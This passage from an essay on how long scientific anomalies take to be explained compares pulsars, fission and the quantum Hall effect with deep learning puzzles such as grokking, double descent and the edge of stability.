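So the period alone gives a minimum density. For the first pulsar, with a period of 1.33 seconds, the minimum is about 8 × 10¹⁰ kilograms per cubic metre. White dwarfs reach about 10¹¹, according to the lecture notes *Rotation-Powered Pulsars*, so a white dwarf could be just dense enough. But early in 1968 Bell found a pulsar with a period of 0.25 seconds, which requires at least 2.3 × 10¹², more than twenty times the maximum for a white dwarf. A neutron star has a density of about 10¹⁸.

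Vibration was harder to exclude. A star's slowest vibration takes about as long as its fastest possible rotation, so white dwarfs vibrate too slowly to produce the pulses. Hewish had suggested that a white dwarf might vibrate in a higher, faster harmonic, but Gold thought this unlikely because the pulses had a detailed shape that kept repeating. Neutron stars vibrate too fast, but they can rotate at any speed below their limit, so they could rotate slowly enough to match the pulses.

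Gold also predicted that if a pulsar's rotation supplied the energy for its radiation, the pulsar would gradually slow down, and that astronomers would find others with shorter periods. That autumn they found one in the Crab Nebula, the debris of a stellar explosion seen in 1054. Its period of 0.033 seconds requires a density over a thousand times that of any white dwarf. By February 1969 they had also found that it was slowing down, as Physics Today's *Short‐Period Pulsar Slows By 38 Nanoseconds Per Day* (1969) reported.

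The rate of slowing gives a rough age for the pulsar. If the star started out spinning much faster and its magnetic field has braked it ever since, its age is about half its period divided by the rate at which the period grows. That comes to about 1,200 years, reasonably close to the actual 900. Gold also showed that the energy the star loses as it slows matches the energy needed to keep the nebula shining.

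The three-month lag depends on where the count starts and what it covers. In 1965 Hewish and his student Okoye detected a radio source in the Crab Nebula that was much too small for the usual explanation. It was the Crab pulsar, though they did not know that it pulsed, so the count could start almost three years earlier. Gold explained the timing of the pulses but not how the star produces radio waves. *The Discoveries*, a history of the subject, notes that nobody had predicted such a powerful radio beam, and in 1974 Hewish still knew of no satisfactory theory of it.

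### Barium from uranium

In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were bombarding uranium with neutrons in Berlin and identifying the radioactive products by their chemistry. Some products behaved like radium, which is chemically very similar to barium. They had used barium to carry the radioactive traces out of solution, so they had to tell the two elements apart. They crystallised the mixture in stages, which was known to concentrate radium in some of the crystals. As a control they added a genuine isotope of radium. The genuine radium concentrated as expected, but their product stayed evenly spread through the barium.

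The product therefore had to be barium. A barium nucleus has 56 protons and a uranium nucleus has 92, but no known nuclear reaction removed more than a few protons. Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, wrote that as chemists they ought to call it barium but could not yet bring themselves to "take such a drastic step". The journal received their paper on 22 December 1938.

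Hahn had already written to Lise Meitner, a physicist and long-standing colleague who had fled Berlin that summer. She discussed his letter with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, in a Swedish village, probably on 24 December, according to Stuewer (2013), in *An Act of Creation*. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Particles at a drop's surface have fewer neighbours attracting them than particles inside, so the drop tends to keep its surface small. This surface tension holds the drop together, but in a nucleus the electric repulsion between protons works against it. Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, estimated that the repulsion cancels the surface tension in a nucleus with about 100 protons. Uranium has nearly that many. When it absorbs a neutron, the added energy can make the nucleus wobble, stretch, narrow in the middle and split in two.

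They estimated the energy released in two ways. One was to work out how hard the two new nuclei repel each other. If one is barium, with 56 protons, the other must be krypton, with 36. With their centres about 15 femtometres apart (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), the energy of repulsion is roughly

E = 56 × 36 × 1.44 / 15 ≈ 190 MeV

where 1.44 is the energy in MeV of two protons one femtometre apart, and an MeV is a million electronvolts. The other way was to compare masses. Removing a proton or neutron from uranium takes about 7.6 MeV on average, but in nuclei about half as large it takes about 8.5 MeV. Uranium that has absorbed a neutron contains 236 of these particles, so splitting it should release about 236 × 0.9 ≈ 210 MeV. Meitner and Frisch did both calculations with the figures of their day and got about 200 MeV each time. Burning a carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts.

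So much energy should be easy to detect. Back in Copenhagen, Frisch lined a gas-filled chamber with uranium and placed a neutron source next to it. He expected fragments with up to 100 MeV each, which would knock electrons off the gas and produce large electrical pulses. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (Frisch, 1939) reports about 15 such pulses a minute, the largest corresponding to at least 70 MeV. When he removed either the uranium or the neutron source, he recorded none in several hours. He and Meitner submitted the explanation and the experiment on 16 January 1939, 23 days after they first discussed Hahn's letter. Niels Bohr had understood the idea as soon as Frisch told him, and by 25 February he had discussed its mechanism in *Disintegration of Heavy Nuclei*.

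### The four years before barium

Those 23 days came after a long period of confusion. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. They hoped that uranium would absorb a neutron and become element 93, and perhaps then element 94. Each new substance would have had its own half-life, the time in which half of it decays, so they expected one or two new half-lives. They found more than four. By 1937 the Berlin group had found at least nine, and had to assume that several nuclei had unusual long-lived excited states (Pearson, 2015). If the anomaly began with Fermi's surplus half-lives, it took more than four years to explain. *A brief history of the "Delayed" discovery of nuclear fission* calls this "an abnormally long time" for nuclear physics in that period.

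Physicists already had most of what they needed to explain fission. George Gamow had invented the liquid-drop model in 1928, and by 1933 Werner Heisenberg had established that middle-sized nuclei are more tightly bound than uranium. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that uranium might be breaking into several large pieces, but she gave no mechanism (*On the Discovery of Fission*, Inference) and did no experiment.

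Pearson blames the delay mainly on a belief that neutrons could not knock anything heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. The belief had a respectable basis in Gamow's explanation of alpha decay, which calculated how likely a particle is to get through the electrical barrier around a nucleus. Pearson calculates that, under the same theory, a slow neutron striking uranium would be 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split the nucleus into equal halves as to eject an alpha particle. The calculation treats the neutron as striking one piece of the nucleus while the rest stays passive. In 1936 Bohr replaced that picture with one in which the whole nucleus shares the neutron's energy, but he did not see that this made fission possible.

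Sime (2015) points out in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* that chemists also made a mistake. They expected elements beyond uranium to behave like transition metals, so they mistook fragments of uranium for new elements. Pearson replied that Fermi might have dismissed Noddack even without this mistake, since he had already disregarded the many half-lives, which were a warning sign.

Several people came close to discovering fission earlier. Strassmann thought he had found barium in 1936, and Meitner told him to throw the result away. Fermi put uranium in the same kind of chamber that Frisch later used, but he wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to block its natural alpha particles, and the foil also stopped the fission fragments. Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, wrote in Physics Today (1989) that discovering fission in 1935 would have been easy if any of them had grasped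 the importance of Noddack's article.

The fission case weakens the argument for expecting months. Physicists had nearly all the theory they needed by 1936, but they could explain each new half-life by adding another element or excited state, which they could not do with barium. The explanation came within weeks of a clean measurement, but getting that measurement took years, partly because physicists believed, from existing theory, that there was no point in looking.

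### Plateaus in the Hall resistance

When a current flows along a thin conducting layer in a magnetic field, the field pushes the moving electrons to one side, and a voltage builds up across the layer. This is the Hall effect. The sideways voltage divided by the current is the *Hall resistance*, which in classical physics is

R = B/ne

where B is the magnetic field, n is the number of electrons per unit area and e is the charge of an electron. It should rise in a straight line as the field gets stronger. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing and his colleagues found that at low temperature and high field it rises in steps instead, with flat *plateaus* between them. The plateaus lie at h/ie², where h is Planck's constant and i is a whole number. This is the *integer quantum Hall effect*. Physics Today's *Quantum Hall Effect Shows Surprising Even‐Denominator Plateau* (1988) says the plateaus agreed with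 a simple theory to a few parts in a hundred million.

The simple theory treats electrons one at a time. In a magnetic field the electrons move in circles, and quantum mechanics restricts them to certain energies, called *Landau levels*. Each level has room for eB/h electrons per unit area. If the electrons exactly fill i levels, then n = ieB/h, and the classical formula gives R = h/ie². For one full level this is about 25,813 ohms. The resistance stays at this value over a range of fields because impurities trap some of the electrons. When the field changes slightly, the number of trapped electrons changes, but trapped electrons carry no current.

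The precision of the plateaus was still surprising in such imperfect materials. In 1981 Laughlin explained it with a thought experiment. He imagined bending the layer into a loop and gradually passing extra magnetic flux through the hole. After one quantum of flux, h/e, the system is back in its original state, except that some electrons may have moved from one edge to the other. The number that moved equals i, and because it must be whole, small imperfections in the material cannot change it slightly.

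In March 1982 Tsui, Störmer and Arthur Gossard submitted a paper reporting a plateau at 3h/e², about 77,400 ohms, in a purer material. The plateau appeared when the lowest Landau level was only one third full. The one-electron theory does not explain this plateau, because two thirds of the level is empty and an electron can move into the empty states without extra energy. Under Laughlin's earlier argument, one quantum of flux would also have to move a third of an electron. The discoverers suggested that the electrons might have formed a triangular crystal.

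Laughlin proposed a liquid instead, in a paper published in May 1983. He guessed a wave function for all the electrons at once:

Ψ = ∏(zⱼ − zₖ)³ exp(−Σ|zⱼ|²/4ℓ²)

Each z gives the position of one electron as a complex number, x + iy. The product runs over all pairs of electrons, and ℓ is a length set by the magnetic field. The squared magnitude of Ψ gives the probability of finding the electrons in a particular arrangement. As two electrons approach each other, their factor shrinks as the cube of the distance between them, so the probability falls as the sixth power of that distance. The electrons therefore keep well apart, which reduces the energy of their repulsion. The power must be odd because exchanging two electrons must reverse the sign of the wave function. A power of 3 describes a level that is exactly one third full, and a power of 5 describes one that is one fifth full.

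The fractional charge follows from the same formula. Multiplying Ψ by ∏(zⱼ − z₀) keeps every electron away from the point z₀, which makes a small hole in the liquid there. Doing this three times at the same point gives the factor ∏(zⱼ − z₀)³, which is exactly what one more electron at z₀ would contribute. Three holes therefore leave room for one electron, so each hole lacks a third of an electron's charge. The holes are a feature of the whole liquid, not pieces of an electron, but they move about and carry current like particles with charge e/3.

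Physicists quickly accepted Laughlin's explanation. *Theory of the Quantized Hall Conductance* called his wave function elegant and proposed others for further fractions. Exact computer solutions for a handful of electrons agreed closely with the wave function he had guessed. In 1984 he received an American government award whose citation, in OSTI's *Robert B. Laughlin, 1984*, credits him with "providing an understanding" of the effect.

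No one measured the charge directly until 1997, when groups at the Weizmann Institute in Israel and at Saclay in France let a weak current leak across a narrow constriction in the electron layer and measured its fluctuations. When charges cross at random, the noise is proportional to the current multiplied by the charge of each carrier, much as the same amount of rain is louder on a roof when it falls in large drops than as drizzle. The noise was a third of what whole electrons would have produced, which meant that each carrier had a third of an electron's charge.

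Laughlin's formula did not cover every plateau. Its exponent must be odd, so it cannot produce a fraction with an even denominator. In 1987, however, experimenters found a plateau at 5/2. *Observation of an even-denominator quantum-number in the fractional quantum Hall effect* (1987) reports that it appeared within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero, and that the lowest Landau level had no counterpart under similar conditions. The leading idea is that the electrons form pairs, somewhat as in BCS theory, but physicists have continued to argue about which of several paired states is correct. Even among fractions with odd denominators, Laughlin's formula covers only those such as 1/3 and 1/5. Jainendra Jain gave a unified account of the rest, including 2/5 and 3/7, in 1989.

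### Why these explanations came quickly

In each case, physicists could explain the anomaly using known laws, and they had a number that most rival theories could not reproduce. A period of 0.25 seconds was too short for a white dwarf. Theories of independent electrons could not explain a Hall plateau at one-third filling of a Landau level. The barium had 36 fewer protons than the uranium it came from, too large a difference for any theory in which the nucleus changed only slightly.

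Quick tests also helped in two of the three cases. Frisch needed about two weeks to detect the fragments of split uranium nuclei, and astronomers confirmed that the Crab pulsar was slowing within a year of Gold's proposal. The test of fractional charge took 14 years, but most physicists accepted the theory before then.

But these conditions are much easier to recognise in hindsight. In March 1987 the cuprates seemed to meet all of them: physicists knew the basic laws, the resistance vanished at a well-defined temperature, and laboratories around the world could make samples. A forecaster relying on these conditions would have wrongly predicted a quick explanation.

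Deep learning does fairly well on measurement and testing. Researchers can compare the measured exponent of a scaling law with the one a theory predicts, and they can often test a prediction by training another network. It is much less clear that the field has the basic laws it needs.

### The decades of preparation

Critics of the optimistic view can object that its short lags leave out most of the work. Gold needed only three months to explain pulsars because others had already spent decades developing the theory of neutron stars. The lags are much longer when counted from an essential earlier idea.

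| Anomaly | Lag from clear signal to explanation | Earlier idea | Years from idea to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsars | 3 months | Neutron stars (1934) | 34 |
| Nuclear fission | 4 weeks | Liquid-drop model (1928) | 10 |
| Integer quantum Hall effect | 1 year | Landau levels (1930) | 51 |
| Fractional quantum Hall effect | 1 year | Landau levels (1930) | 53 |

The longer figures are not better estimates of the lag. Baade and Zwicky were not trying to explain pulsars in 1934, and for most of the next 34 years there were no observations of pulsars to explain. Many other effects also depend on Landau levels, so adding those five decades to the lag of each one would count the same work many times. The starting point is also arbitrary, since Landau levels themselves depend on the quantum mechanics of 1925–26.

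But the objection matters for a forecast, because the short lags are the relevant ones only if the basic theory of deep learning already exists. Otherwise, the estimate should also include the time needed to develop that theory.

The lags were also short because of when the instruments arrived. Pulsars had been emitting radio waves long before 1967, but nobody had looked for such rapid pulses with a large enough telescope. If Hewish's telescope had existed in 1920, equally capable astronomers would have found pulsars 12 years before anyone discovered the neutron, and would have waited many years for an explanation. Kamerlingh Onnes was in this position, because his laboratory learned to liquefy helium well before anyone had the theory to explain the superconductivity he discovered with it.

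Deep learning researchers have been able to make measurements easily from the start, so they are likely to find many regularities before a theory exists to explain them. In this respect the field looks more like superconductivity in 1911 than astronomy in 1968. Explanations could still come quickly if the necessary ideas already exist in statistics or physics and nobody has applied them correctly, as with fission, where the liquid-drop model was already ten years old when Meitner and Frisch used it to explain the barium.

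## The case that engineered, fully observable systems are explained faster

Because neural networks are easy to measure, researchers may find many regularities and no theory to explain them, but they also have an advantage that the physicists in the earlier cases lacked. Kamerlingh Onnes could not follow individual electrons through his mercury, and Hewish could not stop a pulsar and restart it with one thing changed, but researchers can trace individual activations through a neural network and rerun it with a single change. Some researchers conclude that they will explain deep learning sooner than scientists have usually explained natural phenomena.

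### Exact copies and free intervention

Simon and colleagues base much of their optimism on this full observability. Scientists who study other complex systems often have to infer the governing equations from observations, but people wrote the equations for deep learning. Besides the weights, researchers can record every *activation*, the value that one artificial neuron takes for a given input. A neuron is one of the sums that a layer computes, after the nonlinear function. The remaining obstacle is complexity. Simon and colleagues think it hides simple regularities, as it does in a gas, which has countless molecules but a short law relating its pressure, volume and temperature.

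Interpretability researchers make a similar argument by comparing their work with neuroscience. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. A neuroscientist can record only some of a brain's neurons, noisily and for a limited number of stimuli. An interpretability researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network without noise, for millions of images, and return to the same unchanged neurons for more data. Even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show how strong each one is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, but an artificial network's weights provide both.

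Researchers can also intervene freely. In 2018, David Bau and colleagues made trees and windows disappear from an image generator's pictures by switching off chosen neurons. In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of a vision network from scratch and spliced their version into the model. To find out what a neuron detects, a researcher can start with an image of random noise and adjust it step by step until the neuron responds strongly. If a whole dog's head appears, rather than only an eye, the neuron probably detects dogs' heads.

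Researchers can also all study the same network. Two neuroscientists never have the same brain to study, and they soon lose access to the neurons they have recorded. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars, so each can build on what the others have found. Simon made the same comparison in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, saying that theorists of the brain can write down any model they like but can measure very little.

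The comparison shows that artificial networks are easier to study than brains. But brains are unusually hard to study, so artificial networks could still take decades to explain. Olah's claim is also conditional. He notes that brilliant neuroscientists have only started to understand the brain after decades of research, and concludes that his field should exploit its advantages "as ruthlessly as possible" if it is to make rapid progress.

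### Networks that nobody designed

The usual reply is that people engineer the training process but not the network it produces. Amodei, who repeats Olah's remark that AI systems are grown, compares training to raising a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows, but its exact shape is impossible to predict and hard to explain afterwards. Ordinary software, by contrast, does something because a programmer wrote an instruction for it.

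Daniel Kunin, who wrote the learning mechanics paper with Simon, accepts this point. He told Imbue that a bridge engineer designs the bridge itself and can work out how each choice affects whether it will fall. The designer of a neural network sets up a process that produces the network, so the designer's choices affect the result only indirectly.

This weakens the claim that people will understand networks because they made them, but not the claim about observability. Even so, complete recordings can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside language models, they found that a few neurons each represented one recognisable thing, while the great majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They call this *superposition*. A network that stores concepts as combinations of neurons can hold more concepts than it has neurons. According to Amodei, superposition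 blocked progress for a while, until researchers adapted a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, to find combinations that correspond to single concepts. They found over 30 million of these *features* in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

This seems to weaken one of the advantages Olah listed: image networks have few distinct neurons to study because they reuse the same weights across different parts of a picture. He put the number at about 1,000 for the early stages of vision in InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in the corresponding area of the human brain. A team can examine 1,000 neurons one by one but not a billion features, so Anthropic uses an AI system to label them. Biologists and engineers have had similar trouble understanding small worms and computer chips from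 complete maps.

The reply is a bigger problem for mechanistic interpretability than for learning mechanics, because people wrote the rules of training but not the algorithms inside a trained network. But *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response to Simon and colleagues, objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network. Simon and colleagues largely agree about this division of labour. They think it is nearly hopeless to build a theory that tracks the individual weights of a practical system, and they aim to predict averages instead.

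### Who can observe the largest models

Full observability also depends on access. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their most capable models, so most scientists can send these models questions and read the answers, but cannot record their activations, switch off a neuron or rerun their training. These models are therefore less observable to them than a laboratory mouse, in which neuroscientists can record and switch off neurons.

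Cost limits the companies' own researchers as well. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Saving a copy after each of 100,000 training steps would take 20 million gigabytes, not counting any recorded activations. To see what would have happened with different data, the company would have to pay for the training again. Researchers who can rerun a small network thousands of times might rerun a leading model once or never.

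This matters less if small networks behave like large ones. Amodei says that academics can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, and some developers publish the weights of fairly capable models. Simon and colleagues point to regularities that hold across networks of many sizes and designs. But somebody has to check whether an explanation from a small network also holds for larger ones, and only a few companies can do that for the largest models.

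### Five puzzles and their lags

Deep learning is old enough to have its own record of how long anomalies took to explain. If full observability shortens that time, the times in this record should be short.

| Puzzle | Reported | First partial account | Lag | Still open or disputed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of stability | 2021 (first sign 2018) | 2022 | 1 year (4 from first sign) | Why the loss surface gets sharper during training |
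| Grokking | 2022 | 2023, for modular addition | 1 year | What causes the delay |
| Double descent | 2019 (noticed earlier) | 2019–20, for linear models | About 1 year | The mechanism in deep networks with noisy data |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | 2018 | 3 years | Why it helps as much as it does |
| Good performance with more weights than seem necessary | 1995 | 2020, for linear regression | 25 years | Which solutions training favours, and why |

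Four of the five lags are short, but each explanation in the table covers only a special case or part of the puzzle, a lower standard than BCS theory met. The dates also bias the lags downward, since a puzzle reported in 2021 cannot yet have taken more than about five years to explain.

### The edge of stability

The edge of stability is the best example for people who think observability helps. The *sharpness* of the loss is how much the loss surface curves in its most curved direction. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they trained networks by gradient descent with step size η, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value.

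The number 2/η comes from a short calculation. Suppose that the loss along one direction is a simple bowl, L = ½hx², where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the bottom. The gradient is hx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηhx(t) = (1 − ηh)x(t)

If h is greater than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηh is below −1, and each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side. With η = 0.01 the limit is h = 200. At h = 210 the factor is −1.1, so the distance from the bottom grows by 10 percent at every step. Training does not diverge once the sharpness passes 2/η, although this calculation implies that it should.

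Alex Damian and colleagues explained why in 2022. Unlike a perfect bowl, a real loss surface has a curvature h that changes as the network moves in some other direction, y. The loss is then roughly ½h(y)x², and its slope in the y direction is ½h′(y)x², where h′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with y. Gradient descent moves downhill, towards smaller h, and this movement gets stronger as the oscillation grows because the slope is proportional to x². So the oscillation pushes the network into a flatter region, where the oscillation dies down. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues extended this into a description of the whole path of the weights, and Simon and colleagues report that its quantitative predictions closely match experiments.

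Researchers would probably not have reached this result so fast without full observability. Sharpness depends on all the network's weights, and Cohen's team could compute it throughout training and repeat the run with other step sizes. But the account explains only why sharpness stops rising, not why it rises in the first place. Theorists have proved that it rises in networks without the nonlinear functions, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The results are also most complete for training that uses the entire dataset at every step. Developers train large models on small random batches, usually with more elaborate update rules, and the theory does not yet fully cover these methods.

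### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples while it still does badly on new ones, and much later its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network does the sum. It represents each number as an angle around a circle, by its sine and cosine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

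cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far around the circle each unit goes. The network then scores every possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. It does this for several values of w and adds the scores. The researchers also found that the network built this mechanism gradually, well before its accuracy on new examples jumped.

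This account describes the algorithm the network ends up with, but it does not settle why the network takes so long to learn it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) treats that as a separate question. Much of the disagreement about the delay concerns *weight decay*, a common addition to the training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) analyses linear models in which some combinations of weights have no effect on the training examples but do affect new ones. Once the model fits its training examples, only weight decay can correct those combinations, and the time this takes is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. Experiments on modular addition by Manir and Rupa (2026) also suggest that weight decay is essential. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*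 (2026) reports that networks in those experiments with too little weight decay fitted the training data but stayed at low accuracy on new examples.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, obtained grokking with no weight decay at all. Their model receives one faint input that always reveals the right answer, along with hundreds of inputs of pure noise. It soon fits most of the training answers from chance patterns in the noise and learns the useful input much later, because that input is faint. In this model, weight decay can even prevent learning. The contribution of the useful input ends up at

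1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if the result is negative. A value of 1 means that the model relies on the useful input completely. λ is the strength of the weight decay, ε is the strength of the useful input, and q is roughly the share of the answers' variation that the noise inputs cannot fit. In one experiment there were 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, so q was about 1 − 360/400 = 0.1. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the formula gives zero, and the model never generalised. With λ = 0 it did.

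These results are compatible, because the models differ and similar learning curves can have different causes. But they make it hard to say that researchers have explained grokking. Four years after the first report, Kim calls it poorly understood despite extensive study.

Grokking may also matter little in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it usually appears only on small artificial datasets, and that attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings have failed. They argue that researchers should use such puzzles to test broad theories rather than invent a separate explanation for each. If they are right, the short lag for modular addition is weak evidence of how long the important puzzles will take to explain, since researchers found the mechanism quickly partly because the task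 was so small.

### Double descent

Textbooks used to teach that a model's error on new data first falls and then rises as the model gets more adjustable weights, because a large model fits the noise in its training examples. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues gave the name *double descent* to a pattern others had noticed before, in which the error falls again if the model keeps growing.

Linear regression, the simplest kind of model, already shows it. Suppose that there are n training examples, that the model has p weights, and that its inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1. If the training answers contain noise of variance σ², the noise adds this much to the average squared error on new data:

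σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1

σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is greater than n + 1

With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² for 50 weights, 10σ² for 90 and 98σ² for 98. Beyond 100 weights it falls, to 11σ² for 110 and 0.11σ² for 1,000. Near p = n, the model has barely enough weights to fit every example, so the weights must take extreme values to match the noise. With many more weights, many settings fit the examples exactly, and the second formula assumes that training picks the one with the smallest weights, as gradient descent does if it starts from zero.

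Researchers also explained the simple case of double descent within about a year, but they have not finished explaining the general case. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) says that researchers do not yet fully understand the mechanism in deep networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar question how anomalous double descent is, because the number of weights may be a poor measure of a model's complexity, and because the second descent generally disappears when engineers use standard methods for preventing overfitting.

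### Batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 as an engineering trick that makes neural networks train faster. It rescales the values inside a network so that each neuron's input has a similar average and spread across a batch of examples. They argued that training is slower without it because each layer has to keep adjusting to changes in the layers before it.

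Three years later, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested that explanation by adding random noise after the normalization, which made each layer's inputs shift even more than in an ordinary network. These networks still trained about as well as normalized ones without the noise. The group proposed that batch normalization instead makes the loss surface smoother, which lets engineers take larger training steps. The test was easy to run and fairly decisive, as people who stress observability would expect. Even so, researchers had widely used the method for three years with a doubtful explanation, and Simon and colleagues still list normalization layers among the things a solvable model of deep learning might clarify.

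### A question from 1995

The fifth puzzle is the oldest and probably the most important. In 1995, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why neural networks with many parameters don't overfit their data, how many effective parameters they have, and why training doesn't get stuck in poor solutions. In 2020, Lenka Zdeborová observed in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* that all three questions were still open.

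Researchers have made progress on the first. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce those labels perfectly. The same networks do well on new pictures when trained with real labels, so a limit on what they can memorise cannot explain that success. In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when linear regression can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. This requires the data to have a few important directions and a great many unimportant ones, so that the noise spreads thinly across the unimportant ones and does little harm.

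Many researchers suspect that training a deep network favours simple functions in some similar way. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have made this precise only in highly specific settings, and they list it among their ten open problems. If only a general account counts as an explanation, the case is still unexplained after 31 years and remains censored.

A researcher in 1995 could already record every weight in a neural network, so lack of observability cannot be why explanation has been slow. Networks were much smaller and computers much slower, but the advantage that Simon and colleagues describe already existed. Physicists have likewise known the equations for turbulence for a long time without fully explaining it.

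None of the quick partial accounts needed a theory of natural data. The limit of 2/η follows from the update rule. The data for modular addition is a table of sums, and the formulas for double descent assume random numbers. Breiman's first question is harder because the answer depends on what photographs and sentences are like. Zdeborová points out that training even a simple network is computationally prohibitive in the worst case, so real data must have some property that makes learning possible. Researchers can read every training example but still cannot describe that property simply.

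## The case that no base rate can be drawn

Double descent seems to have taken about a year to explain in linear models, counting from 2019, when Belkin and colleagues named it. A forum post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, credits them with discovering it. But Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, point out that another group had demonstrated it in 1989. Counting from then, the explanation took about 30 years.

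Sceptics about base rates think most historical figures for the lag between an anomaly's discovery and its explanation are unreliable. They also doubt that the cases people remember are typical, or similar enough to each other to be averaged. If they are right, nobody can use the histories of pulsars and superconductors to forecast how long deep learning will take to explain.

### Facts that nobody found odd

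Lightman and Gingerich's 1992 paper on retrorecognition is the best support for the sceptics' doubts about starting dates. It gives five examples of facts that, Lightman and Gingerich argue, scientists saw as anomalies only after explaining them.

The oldest example is the apparent backward motion of the planets. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but it reverses for a while, only around the time when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. In Ptolemy's model, from about AD 140, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger one. The planet appears to reverse when it is at the point of the small circle nearest the Earth. Nothing in the geometry connects that moment with the Sun, so Ptolemy had to assume that Mars moved at just the right rate to reverse when it was opposite the Sun. In Copernicus's model, Mars appears to reverse when the Earth overtakes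 it. The Earth is then between Mars and the Sun, so Mars has to be opposite the Sun in the sky. According to Lightman and Gingerich, Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the generation after Copernicus, was the first person to call Ptolemy's assumption a problem.

The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, as anyone with a map could have noticed by the early seventeenth century. Most geologists treated the fit as a curiosity because they believed that land could move only up and down. Alexander von Humboldt suggested around 1800 that the lands had once been joined, and Alfred Wegener argued for it in 1912 with evidence from rocks and fossils. Most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, when magnetic patterns in the ocean floor provided convincing evidence and the theory of plate tectonics supplied a mechanism.

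Before Darwin, most naturalists thought a creator had fitted each animal to its surroundings. They should therefore have been puzzled by upland geese, which have webbed feet but rarely go near water, and by cave rats, which have large eyes but are blind. Lightman and Gingerich say that naturalists did not recognise these misfits as anomalies until Darwin explained them in 1859. His explanation was that animals inherit traits from ancestors that lived differently, and a trait can persist after it stops being useful.

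The fourth example is the equality of two kinds of mass. In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass mᵢ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore has the acceleration

a = (m_g/mᵢ)g

where g is the strength of gravity. Galileo wrote in 1592 that balls of gold and copper fall almost exactly together, which means that the ratio m_g/mᵢ is the same for both. Newton hung two equal wooden boxes on 11-foot threads, filled one with wood and the other with the same weight of gold, and saw them swing in step for a long time. His theory gave no reason for this, so he simply assumed that the two masses were equal. Einstein remarked in 1911 that the equal fall of all bodies still had no place in the foundations of physics. In his general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, gravity is a matter of geometry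 and the equality is a necessary part of the theory.

The last example comes from cosmology. Let Ω be the ratio of the universe's gravitational energy to the energy of its expansion. A universe with Ω exactly 1 is called flat. In any other universe without a cosmological constant, the Big Bang equations give

|Ω − 1| = c²/Ṙ²

where c is the speed of light and Ṙ is the speed at which the universe's radius of curvature grows. Gravity slows the expansion, so Ṙ falls and Ω moves away from 1. In 1992 cosmologists were sure only that Ω was between 0.1 and 10, but even that meant it had started within about 10⁻⁵⁹ of 1. Robert Dicke raised this *flatness problem* in 1969, and for years few cosmologists took it seriously. In 1981 Alan Guth proposed *inflation*, a very brief period of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe. Inflation makes Ṙ enormous, which drives Ω very close to 1.

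The lag in each case depends heavily on where the count starts.

| Anomaly | Explanation | Lag from an early start | Lag from a late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars reverses only when opposite the Sun | Copernicus, 1543 | About 1,400 years, from Ptolemy | Below zero, from Gemma Frisius |
| Fit of the continents | Plate tectonics, late 1960s | About 350 years, from early maps | About 55 years, from Wegener |
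| Badly adapted animals | Natural selection, 1859 | Centuries, with no clear start | Zero, from Darwin |
| Equality of the two masses | General relativity, 1915 | 323 years, from Galileo | 4 years, from Einstein's remark |
| Flatness | Inflation, 1981 | 12 years, from Dicke | Zero, from Guth |

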